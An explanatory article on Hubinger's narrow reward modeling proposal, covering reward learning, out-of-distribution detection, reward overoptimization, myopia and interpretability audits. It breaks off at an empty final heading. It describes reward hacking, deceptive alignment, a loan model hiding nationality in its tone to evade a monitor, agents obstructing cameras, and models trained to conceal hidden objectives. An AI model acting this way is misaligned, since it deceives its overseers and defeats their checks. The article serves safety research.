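# Narrow reward modeling plus transparency tools: Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal for safe advanced AI

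## What did Hubinger propose, and how would it work?

Narrow reward modeling plus transparency tools is a proposal for building an advanced AI system that does one kind of work safely. A developer trains two neural networks together: an agent that performs the task, and a reward model that learns from human feedback to score how well the agent's behavior matches what people want. The agent learns to earn high scores, and it halts when it encounters a situation unlike those in its training. A person also examines both networks with transparency tools (often called "interpretability tools"), which are methods for finding out what a neural network computes internally.

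Evan Hubinger made the proposal in 2020, when he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. On May 29 he posted *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend. Narrow reward modeling is the seventh of the eleven. A paper version with the same title, Hubinger (2020), went up on a preprint server that December. Hubinger has since moved to the AI company Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) described him as alignment science lead there in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

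All eleven proposals assume that advanced AI will come out of something like present-day machine learning. Many people at MIRI doubted that anyone could make such AI safe and were looking for different foundations. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*, Hubinger explained that he shared their main worry but was more hopeful. He ordered the list for teaching purposes and did not rank the proposals. He also warned that each entry is his own version of an idea, which the people who first proposed it might not endorse. This matters for the seventh entry, because the researchers he builds on there were aiming at something much broader than a single task.

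### The four criteria

Hubinger judges every proposal on four criteria, including outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment concerns whether a model that pursued the training objective would be one we want. Inner alignment concerns whether the model that training produces pursues that objective. Inner alignment can fail even when outer alignment succeeds, as Hubinger explained with a maze example in the Future of Life Institute interview. Suppose a developer rewards a network for reaching the end of a maze, and the network learns to plan routes. It may be planning routes to the end, or to something else that happened to coincide with the end in the training mazes, and the developer can't tell which from good training scores.

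The other two criteria are training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A proposal is training competitive if a developer with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system could do the work people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger points out that doing nothing is quite safe in itself but helps no one. He includes these criteria because a safe method that nobody uses doesn't reduce the danger from other developers' AI.

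One reader of the Alignment Forum post doubted that the last two criteria are distinct. If more training always improves performance, then being too expensive to train and not performing well enough are the same problem. Someone replied that most training setups eventually plateau and need better algorithms to improve further. For the seventh proposal, the distinction seems to hold, since no amount of extra training on one task will produce a system that does every task.

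### The design, step by step

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem that reward modeling addresses with the example of a robot that has to clean a table. Nobody knows how to write a formula for "clean" in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and with a rough formula, the robot could satisfy the formula but leave the table dirty. The same example can illustrate Hubinger's steps.

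He begins by training a reward model and an agent together on one such task. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and shifting toward whatever earned more reward. A person looks at samples of what it does and gives feedback, the reward model adjusts its scores to fit, and the agent goes on training against the adjusted scores. Hubinger takes this loop from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a DeepMind research agenda by Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018). Training the two at once lets people close loopholes that the agent finds in the reward model. The agenda points to experiments in which the reward model had stopped learning and the agent learned to exploit it, because nobody could correct the model without new feedback.

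Hubinger would also train the agent to halt whenever its situation differs enough from those in training. A robot that has only encountered kitchen tables might stop at a workbench full of open paint tins. Halting is meant to prevent habits that were harmless in training from doing damage elsewhere. Recognizing unfamiliar situations, known as out-of-distribution detection, is a separate research problem, and Hubinger only cites an existing method for it. As he describes it, the agent learns to halt during training, so the safeguard depends on that training having worked.

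So far, the person has judged only what the agent does. Hubinger would also have them look inside the reward model and give feedback on what they find. Suppose the table robot's reward model gives high scores whenever the camera sees no crumbs. A robot that pushes crumbs under a plate would score as well as one that wipes them up, and a person watching short clips might never notice. Someone who could see which features of the picture determine the score would be more likely to notice the problem.

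The person then inspects the agent in the same way. Hubinger says this gives the developer a "mulligan", a golf term for a free second shot. If the inspection turns up something dangerous, the developer can throw the model away and train another. The term comes from *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger's 2019 account of the thinking of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah expected a second try to help a good deal with ordinary faults, as long as the model isn't actively deceiving the tools.

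The same account describes another use of transparency tools that Hubinger's proposal also relies on. A developer can feed the results of an inspection back into training, so that the model gets credit for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer, much as a teacher asks students to show their work. Olah and his coauthors had already seen the danger that the model may learn only to look right to the inspector. This use is also in tension with the mulligan, because an inspection that has shaped the model is weaker evidence about it afterwards than one that played no part in training. Hubinger doesn't say how often the person should look, or how to turn a remark about a network's internals into a number that training can use.

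### Learning a reward from comparisons

Hubinger's text also gives no formula for turning ordinary human feedback into scores, but a standard one exists. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes it as the common way to learn a reward function from people's preferences, and *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) calls the statistical model behind it widely used. The formula uses comparisons, which Christiano and colleagues found easier for people to give than absolute scores in some tasks.

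In their experiments a person saw two video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. The person could also call it a tie or decline to compare. The reward model, for its part, gives a score to every moment of a clip. Write r(A) for the sum of the scores over clip A, and r(B) for the sum over clip B. The probability that the person will prefer A is then, according to the reward model,

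P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the two clips have equal totals, the predicted chance that the person will prefer A is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's total rises further above B's. For example, if clip A totals 2.0 and clip B totals 0.5, then r(B) − r(A) is −1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and 1 divided by 1.22 is about 0.82. The reward model therefore predicts that the person will prefer A about 82% of the time.

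The person now answers, and training measures the prediction's error as a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the chosen answer. If the person agrees and picks A, the loss is −ln(0.818), or 0.20. If the person picks B, it is −ln(0.182), or 1.70. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss summed over all the comparisons. When the person picks A, training therefore nudges A's total up and B's down. When the person picks B, it does the opposite, and the push is about four and a half times as large, because its size equals the probability that the reward model gave to the rejected answer (0.82 if the person picks B, 0.18 if the person picks A).

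The formula uses only differences between totals, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the scores before training the agent on them. They liken the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They also allowed for carelessness by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. In the example, this lowers the prediction from 82% to 79%. More usefully, it keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%, so that a single mistaken answer can't badly distort the scores.

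The method needed little human time. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, and the experiments with real human feedback used between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which the researchers had no obvious way to write a reward by hand. But anyone can judge a backflip in seconds, and much of the work people want advanced AI to do is harder to judge.

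### What Hubinger took from DeepMind and what he added

Leike and colleagues describe reward modeling as a way to separate learning what to achieve, which the reward model does, from learning how to achieve it, which the agent does. They assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behavior. The second assumption is why a person might train an agent to do things they couldn't do themselves. Hubinger's proposal needs both assumptions, but only within its one task.

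His other ingredients were already in the DeepMind agenda by Leike and colleagues. Lacking a principled solution for situations outside the training data, they suggested detecting such situations and deferring to a human operator. They listed interpretability among five ways to establish trust in a finished agent, along with methods such as testing and formal verification. For the recursive version of their method, they also mentioned feedback on an agent's thinking, but they left it up to the user and warned that it may be hard to give if the agent isn't very interpretable. Hubinger made these options fixed parts of his design. He also confined the agent to the task it was trained on, whereas Leike and colleagues wanted a method that would extend to superhuman agents in many domains.

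Behind the inspection of the agent there is, I would not say a quarrel, but a difference of emphasis.

 

On the DeepMind account, someone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimizing for. Hubinger includes an inner alignment criterion because this may not be true, since an agent can score well in training while pursuing something else. Leike and colleagues do discuss a gap between the reward model and the reward the agent seems to be optimizing, but they attribute it mostly to familiar training problems such as sparse rewards and too little exploration. If those were the only causes, better training would close the gap. Hubinger thinks there may be others, so he has the person examine the agent as well as the reward model.

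### Two other proposals on the list

The first entry on Hubinger's list, reinforcement learning plus transparency tools, uses no learned reward model. The developer trains an agent in an environment that favors honesty, cooperation and acceptance of human correction, roughly as evolution favored cooperation among human ancestors. People then check the agent with transparency tools and other tests. The goals the agent learns depend on which behavior succeeds in that environment, and Hubinger thinks this is very hard to predict when many agents interact. Agents might follow instructions only to gain resources, or learn to cooperate with one another but not with people. In narrow reward modeling, by contrast, a person can correct the objective during training.

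Recursive reward modeling, the eighth entry, keeps the learned reward but drops the restriction to one task. It is meant for work that people can't judge unaided. Leike and colleagues imagine training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading and grading whole novels would take a person far too much work, so agents already trained on simpler jobs summarize the plot, check the grammar and follow the characters' development, and the person grades the novel with their help. The new agent can then help evaluate a more capable one. Hubinger pairs this with relaxed adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model to lower an overseer's estimate of the chance that it would behave catastrophically. The overseer is a person working with the AI's help, whereas in the narrow proposal the person inspecting the two networks has transparency tools but no AI assistant.

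## Would the learned reward be one that people want pursued?

Suppose the table-cleaning robot pursues the score that its reward model gives it. Outer alignment is the question of whether people would like the result. Hubinger's test is whether the reward model, in the limit of training, is correct in every situation that the agent believes is familiar. It can be wrong in all other situations, because the agent should halt in them.

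Under this test, the range of situations the reward model must score correctly depends on how sensitive the detector is. If the robot halts at the slightest novelty, that range is small, but the robot will be stopped much of the time. A more tolerant detector makes the robot more useful but leaves more situations in which a wrong score can do harm.

Hubinger says the answer depends on four things: how good the person's feedback is, how hard it is to train a model to tell familiar situations from unfamiliar ones, whether the reward model will begin to optimize for something, and how far the agent can trick the person into thinking it is doing a good job. He doesn't quantify any of them. They interact over a long training process whose end point nobody knows how to calculate, and he concludes that it is "very hard to determine one way or the other" how outer aligned the proposal is.

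### The quality of the feedback

Unlimited feedback would remove some errors. If a person answers at random one time in ten, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the noise averages out over enough comparisons. But when people make the same mistake consistently, more data only trains the reward model to reproduce it more precisely. Overlooking the crumbs under the plate is one such mistake, which feedback on the reward model's internals might catch.

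Reward models also learn errors that nobody intended to teach. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to score a language model's answers highly when they contained apologies. A developer may not notice such an error because, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a reward model can predict preferences accurately overall on fresh test data and still fail systematically on one group of prompts.

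### Recognizing unfamiliar situations

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the detection method that Hubinger cites. It starts from an older idea, which is to train a generative model (a network that assigns a probability to any input) on the familiar data and treat improbable inputs as unfamiliar.

This can go badly wrong. Ren and colleagues trained such a model on small pictures of clothing and then showed it handwritten digits, which it rated as more probable than the clothes. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a more familiar-looking score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, was 0.091. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The model failed because its score depended heavily on how much of a picture was blank (the correlation was 0.85), whatever the picture showed.

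Their remedy is to train a second model on corrupted copies of the same pictures. Replacing a random 10 to 20% of the pixels usually worked well, since it spoils the shapes but keeps the general statistics of the background. The detector then uses the ratio of the two models' probabilities, or equivalently the difference of their logarithms:

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

Here p(x) and p₀(x) are the probabilities that the original model and the background model give to input x. A low log ratio suggests that x is unfamiliar. With invented numbers, suppose a digit has a log probability of −1,000 under both models, and a shirt has −2,000 under the original model and −2,200 under the background model. Under the original model alone, the digit appears more familiar. The log ratio is 0 for the digit and 200 for the shirt, so the shirt now correctly appears more familiar, because the effect of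 the blank background has cancelled out. In the actual experiment, the AUROC rose from 0.091 to 0.996.

Bacterial DNA was much harder. Ren and colleagues trained on ten known classes of bacteria and tested on 60 classes discovered later. The ratio raised the AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755. With the threshold set to classify 80% of one group correctly, the method still misclassified 47% of the other. New bacteria are often closely related to known ones, and closer relatives tended to be harder to detect. This is discouraging for a narrow agent, because new situations within a single task will mostly resemble familiar ones too. The robot is more likely to encounter a kitchen table with an odd object on it than something that looks nothing like a kitchen.

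Researchers still disagree about how sound such methods are. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) defends the likelihood ratio as a principled method. On its account, successful detectors compare two datasets and differ mainly in how they construct the second, which amounts to a guess about what unfamiliar inputs will look like. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is more pessimistic. It examines a popular family of detectors that rely on a classifier's uncertainty, or on how far an input lies from the training data in the classifier's internal features. Neither measures whether the input is of a kind the classifier has never met, so these detectors make errors that larger models and more data don't remove. According to the same paper, generative models, the family that Ren's method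 belongs to, also have fundamental limitations.

### Why a few missed situations can matter a great deal

Ren's tests used fixed collections of pictures and DNA. An agent partly chooses which situations it ends up in, and this changes the arithmetic.

Suppose the robot could bring about 1,000 situations, 100 of them unfamiliar. The detector catches 90 of the unfamiliar ones and, for simplicity, never stops the robot by mistake. The robot therefore acts in the other 910 situations, of which 10, or 1.1%, are unfamiliar. A developer might accept that rate if situations arrived at random.

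Now suppose that the reward model scores those 10 situations 2 points higher than the other 900, and wrongly so. In a standard idealization of reinforcement learning, where training also penalizes the agent for moving away from its original behavior, each situation gets a weight of exp(k × score). The number k is larger the harder training pushes for reward. The 10 missed situations then make up this share of the agent's choices:

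10 × exp(2k) / (10 × exp(2k) + 900)

| Strength of optimization (k) | Share of choices that are missed, unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 37.8% |
| 3 | 81.8% |
| 4 | 97.1% |

The detector is equally good in every row. If the reward model had underrated the 10 situations, the agent would have avoided them and they would have mattered less than their share. But errors presumably go both ways, and training steers the agent toward the overrated situations. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the resulting mismatch the reward-model generalization gap, the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training data and how well it predicts them on what the optimized agent produces.

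### Experiments with flawed rewards

Ibarz and colleagues (2018) observed this kind of exploitation in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games with a reward model learned from expert demonstrations and comparisons of clips, and the agents beat an imitation baseline in seven. The researchers then froze some finished reward models and trained new agents against them. In several games the predicted reward went up while the real score stayed poor. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the agent kept moving toward a key without picking it up.

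Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the truth. It labeled comparisons, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and watched both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. When they optimized by generating many answers and keeping the one that the proxy scored highest, the gold score followed the curve

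R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, say, the true benefit peaks at d = 5 and is gone by d = 10. Larger proxies did better, but they too could be over-optimized. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the practical lesson is that a high reward-model score isn't enough, and that the finished system needs testing with fresh human judgments and adversarial prompts.

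A developer who watched for a fall in true performance would have caught the problem in Gao's experiment. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that this check would miss. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm to open a middle drawer, with the upper drawer already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, an existing model that scores camera images against an instruction. At the start, the arm succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. When the researchers instead rewarded the arm for completing the task, as recorded by the simulator, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a physical robot, Robometer training also increased wrong-drawer failures, from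 8.3% of trials to 24.2%.

Luo and colleagues explain this with the same exponential weighting as in the table above. Robometer gives most failed runs a low score because the arm achieves very little. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, so it scores far higher. Training replaces low-scoring runs with high-scoring ones, so both successes and wrong-drawer failures become more common, even though Robometer doesn't score the wrong drawer higher than the right one.

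The reward model had also looked accurate beforehand. Its AUROC for telling successes from failures was 0.850, but for telling successes from wrong-drawer failures it was 0.539, hardly better than guessing. The overall figure is an average weighted by how common each type of failure was. Wrong-drawer runs were about 17% of the initial failures, so the AUROC on the remaining 83% works out to about 0.91. These easier cases kept the overall figure high despite the model's poor performance on wrong-drawer failures.

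Out-of-distribution detection, one of Hubinger's safeguards, probably wouldn't have helped, because the arm was already opening the wrong drawer in about one run in seven before this training began. The failure was therefore in-distribution, where his test requires the reward model to be right. Human feedback during training would have had a better chance of helping, since anyone can see which drawer is open. Ibarz, Gao and Luo all trained agents against fixed reward models, whereas Hubinger's would keep learning. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports his choice. It reports that refining the reward model during training helps reduce exploitation, and that a penalty for straying from the original behavior doesn't fully prevent it.

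Some methods can find such errors without waiting for a person to notice. Luo and colleagues derived a check that uses only the agent's runs from before training. It predicts that an outcome will become more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. In a block-stacking task, they used the check to predict which of three arrangements would go wrong, and in that arrangement alone, stacks of the wrong block rose from 20% to 69%. They also repaired the drawer reward by rescoring each run on images in which they had put the other objects back where they started. Wrong-drawer failures then rose by only 1.9 points. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead examines the agent's internal activations. In a language model, the activations for answers that exploit the reward model differed visibly from those for normal answers, though the comparison shown covers only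 eight of each.

### A reward model that optimizes

Hubinger also considers a stranger failure than an apology bonus. With enough training, the reward model might develop its own internal search process. It could then produce scores because of their effects, for instance on what the agent learns, rather than because they match what people want. If those scores agreed with people's judgments wherever people checked, further comparisons would never expose the problem. None of the experiments above tests this. Hubinger proposes using transparency tools to verify that the reward model isn't optimizing anything, so the proposal's outer alignment depends partly on those tools.

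### Agents that only look successful

People can see which drawer is open, but some failures are hidden from their view. The best-known example is from 2017, when OpenAI described its work with DeepMind on learning from human comparisons. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Nothing suggests that the hand was trying to deceive anyone. People had rewarded what looked like a grasp, and the hand learned the easiest way to produce that appearance.

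Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* that failures can become harder to see even when the agent gains nothing from hiding them. A simulated arm had to put a cube in a tray and let go, and a vision-language model (an AI model that takes both images and text) judged the result from a low front camera. The gap under the cube was obvious when the arm held it above the tray's rim, but the tray hid the gap when the cube was just below the rim. In a separate test, the judge model passed 148 of 160 cubes held below the rim and none of 160 held above it.

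The arm trained only on successes that the simulator had confirmed, so the judge's mistakes did not affect what it learned. Training raised its success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. The judge passed 50.0% of the failures in which the arm kept hold of the cube, up from 31.1%, because training had removed a larger share of the obvious failures than of the hidden ones. Failures became rare enough that undetected ones still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts, so the trained arm was safer overall. But a developer who had measured the judge's reliability before training would have overestimated it afterward. The controller that Guan and colleagues used explains part of the shift, since refitting it to all its attempts, good and bad, raised the share that the judge passed by 10.3 points.

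The judge here was an AI model, but the tray would also block the view of a person looking through the same camera. Even unlimited feedback would not remove this kind of error, so it poses the most difficulty for Hubinger's test. More cameras would help when a tray is in the way, but nobody has an equivalent for a long report whose flaws the reader isn't equipped to find.

### Should the optimal agent be the standard?

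Rohin Shah, who summarized the eleven proposals for his Alignment Newsletter, objected to how Hubinger judges outer alignment in a comment on the post. Hubinger considers what a model would do if it performed optimally on the training objective. Shah doesn't usually think of outer alignment that way, because optimal behavior in the real world can be strange in ways that may not matter. For any loss function, the optimal policy is arguably to hack the loss computation so that it always returns zero, or perhaps negative infinity. Even good objectives would therefore fail Hubinger's test.

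In the same comments, another reader asked Hubinger why he counted a possible flaw in an idealized predictor as an outer alignment problem, when it looked like an inner one. Hubinger answered that he meant "outer alignment at optimum". If perfect performance on an objective would itself be harmful, the fault lies in the objective. He cares about the optimum because training keeps getting more powerful. An objective that works for today's models may stop working when stronger ones optimize it harder, as happened in Gao's experiment when the gold score fell. An objective that is safe at its optimum is less likely to fail this way.

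Hubinger has accepted the consequence that Shah pointed out. In the comment thread *Is “outer alignment” meant to be applicable in the general case?*, someone asked him about a model that uses a security hole to change its own reward. Hubinger said he would call this an outer alignment failure, because the ways a loss function can be hacked are part of its specification.

Others have questioned where Hubinger draws the line between outer and inner alignment. The Alignment Forum post *prediction can be outer aligned at optimum* disputes his verdict on the idealized predictor, and a commenter there notes that people commonly use "inner alignment" for any model that does well on its training data but misbehaves in use. By that usage, a robot that fails to halt in an unfamiliar kitchen has an inner alignment problem, although Hubinger lists the detector under outer alignment. *Inner and outer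 alignment decompose one hard problem* rejects the approach of building a grading procedure robust enough for an agent to pursue, and treats the loss as a chisel that shapes the agent rather than a goal for it to adopt.

Shah's example is a weaker objection to narrow reward modeling than to a general agent, because Hubinger's test covers only situations that the agent believes to be familiar. A table-cleaning robot that began rewriting the software behind its reward would be far outside its training, and it would halt if the detector works. But hiding crumbs under a plate or blocking a camera can happen during ordinary work, and the robot hand failed in this way without being anywhere near optimal. Those failures count against the proposal on either definition.

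The choice of definition mainly affects what a developer could do about the uncertainty. If the standard is optimal behavior, no experiment on a real agent can settle the question, so Hubinger's judgment that it is "very hard to determine" is close to unavoidable. If the standard is the behavior that training actually produces, a developer can test the agent on its one task and look for outcomes that the reward model overrates. This would answer the question for that agent at that level of training, but the developer would have to repeat the test after every substantial improvement.

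## Could a person inspecting the models keep deception out?

Testing an agent helps only if it behaves in the tests as it will afterward, and a deceptively aligned model does not. Such a model has a goal that differs from the training objective, and it behaves well in training because this serves that goal. For example, good behavior might keep training from changing the goal or lead people to deploy the model. Good test results are therefore weak evidence of alignment, since a deceptively aligned model would also produce them.

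Hubinger distinguishes deception from a simpler failure, in which a model learns a proxy for the intended goal. For example, a cleaning robot might aim for pictures without crumbs rather than clean tables. This robot isn't hiding its goal, so a person could probably expose the fault by testing it on a few unusual tables, but a deceptively aligned robot would pass the same test by cleaning them properly.

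A table-cleaning robot could hardly deceive people, because deception requires some understanding of how people train and check the system. How much a narrow agent understands about this would depend on its task. Hubinger suggests that STEM AI, the sixth proposal on his list, would be less able to trick people because it trains only on science, engineering and mathematics and doesn't model humans. Narrow reward modeling doesn't guarantee the same protection, because its agent learns to satisfy a model of human judgment.

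According to Hubinger, the proposal's inner alignment depends on whether a person with transparency tools can prevent deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behavior from developing in either the reward model or the agent. In several of the other proposals, the overseer consults a version of the model being trained, so oversight may improve as the model does. In this one, oversight improves only as fast as the tools and the person's skill in using them.

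### Feedback in training and checks afterward

Hubinger prefers to prevent deception during training rather than find it later. He hopes that relaxed adversarial training would push a model away from deception from the start. The narrow proposal can use the person's feedback on its two networks in training in a similar way.

Checking a model after training is harder than checking it during training, because the model may already be deceptive and hiding it. Hubinger discusses this under his first proposal, reinforcement learning plus transparency tools. He finds it "quite plausible" that checks after training would catch a proxy goal but unlikely that they would catch deception, since it could be very difficult to build tools that a model can't trick. He proposes moving the checks into training, which the narrow proposal does. His doubt therefore applies most directly to that proposal's final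 inspection, the "mulligan".

I would extend it to some of the feedback as well.

A person can't inspect a network after every adjustment, so each inspection checks what has already developed since the last one. Hubinger makes this point about a proposal with intermittent oversight, where inspections must be frequent enough to catch deception as it starts. Using inspection results as training feedback also has a weakness, because training a model against a detector can teach it either to be honest or to evade the detector.

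### Two properties to verify

Because deceptive reasoning may be hard to recognize directly, Hubinger suggests verifying simpler properties that would rule it out. The person could check that the reward model performs no optimization and that the agent is myopic, meaning it optimizes only for reward within a short, fixed period.

The check on the reward model comes from microscope AI, the fifth proposal, in which people study a purely predictive model to find out what it has learned. A model that isn't searching for ways to achieve anything has no goal that deception could serve. But Hubinger calls it an open question whether anyone can separate optimization from prediction. A model that can predict someone's best action in a given situation probably has to run some kind of search. A reward model for chess might have to search too, because good players judge a move by looking ahead, and predicting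 their judgments may require the same. Even if the distinction is sound, a model might begin to optimize and become deceptive before the tools could detect the change.

Myopia can apply to a single step or to a whole episode, which is one complete run of the task. Suppose an episode has two steps and the agent chooses among three actions at the start:

| Action | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Extra reward in later episodes |
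|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 10 |

An agent that is myopic per step picks A, because 1 is more than 0. An agent that is myopic per episode adds up both steps and picks B. An agent that counts later episodes picks C, for a total of 12. Deception resembles C because the model gives up something it values now, by acting as its developers want, to get more later. Neither myopic agent has a reason to do this, because neither counts reward from later episodes.

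Per-step myopia may require a reward that is itself myopic, which Hubinger considers a potentially serious limitation. The table robot has to fetch a cloth before it can wipe anything, and a per-step agent won't fetch one unless fetching is itself rewarded. Per-episode myopia allows such planning, but Hubinger expects it to be harder to verify because it may be a much less natural behavior. A per-episode agent trades present reward for future reward, so the inspector would have to establish that it stops doing so exactly where the episode ends. For a per-step agent, it would be enough to find no such trading.

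A commenter on Hubinger's post asked whether myopia was a mathematical property that an algorithm could check, or a label that a person would apply by intuition. Hubinger answered that nobody knew. He guessed myopia would be easier to verify than the absence of deception, but said researchers first needed better transparency tools, a better understanding of the algorithms inside their models, and better definitions of myopia.

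### Training an agent myopically

A developer can at least remove the reward for long-term scheming. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a method that trains an agent on one step at a time but includes a person's foresight in the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action with the highest

reward now + expected future reward,

while MONA favors the action with the highest

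reward now + an overseer's approval now.

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later. In the example above, an overseer who foresees that B will earn 3 at the second step can give it 3 points of approval immediately. B then scores 3 against 1 for A, and the agent picks B without looking ahead. The agent gets no credit for a plan whose benefits the overseer can't see.

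The researchers compared the two methods in three settings, with the same feedback for both. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The feedback on the tests covered their correctness but not their thoroughness. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which were easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

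A loan experiment is closer to the problem of inspection. A model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A second model, the monitor, read everything the first one wrote and penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more critically than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and the monitor almost never penalized it. When the researchers changed only the nationality labels, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's didn't.

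The monitor did not teach the model this evasion. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and it still encoded the information in its tone. They think it was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. However, the monitor did fail to detect the code, although it read every word.

In the third setting, a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected the block. Agents trained over a long enough horizon learned to obstruct the camera's view and push in a second block for more reward, but the one-step agent did not.

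MONA's benefit depends on where the approval comes from. When the researchers based it on the simulated results of each action, the hidden signals about nationality came back. This is a problem for Hubinger's design, in which people give feedback on what the agent has already done. To get the same protection, his reward model would have to learn how promising an action looks to people before they know the outcome.

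Even then, myopic training wouldn't verify that the agent is myopic. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, language models are trained to predict one token at a time, yet they produce coherent paragraphs. The ordinary training in their experiments also gave no reward for anything after an episode ended. If the training objective determined what a model optimizes for, those agents would all optimize only for the current episode, and Hubinger's check for myopia would be unnecessary. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that returns the answers the tests expect.

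### What the tools can find

Another commenter on Hubinger's post found "transparency tools" a bit vague, and added that defining success for such a tool could run into the same alignment problems as specifying a goal. The tools are more concrete now. A common one is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, with only a few active at once. Ideally, each feature has one meaning that a person can recognize.

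*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with a sparse autoencoder built in, so that a person can trace each score to a small number of features. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a preference model out of features from inside a language model. For a test of truthfulness, the researchers looked up the meanings of the ten most prominent features. Four were about judging whether a statement is correct, including one for untrue remarks and one for disagreement.

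This is close to what Hubinger had in mind for feedback on the reward model. Someone who found that a high score depended on a feature for "no visible crumbs" would know what to correct, and if the score were built from features, they might simply reduce that feature's weight. But a list of features may not be enough to rule out optimization, because it can show what a score depends on without showing whether the network searched for that score.

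The best evidence on finished models comes from audits, in which investigators look for a planted behavior. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that it did so. Three of four human teams found the hidden objective. Auditors have since automated the work, partly because people can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. Hubinger helped build AI agents to audit the same model.

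Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended such tests to 56 models in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, using either example conversations or documents that described the behavior. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder or a stronger method. An AI investigator questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

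With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model, by using another AI model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that used the model's internals helped with models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, these tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. That training had only discouraged confessions in words, and none of the models had been trained to evade the internal tools.

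Some failures happened because the investigator didn't follow up on useful evidence. One model wrote programs that cheated by memorizing the test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A person might have followed the clue, so these numbers may underestimate what Hubinger's inspector could do. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. The models also didn't choose when to hide, whereas a deceptively aligned model would.

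### How much assurance developers have

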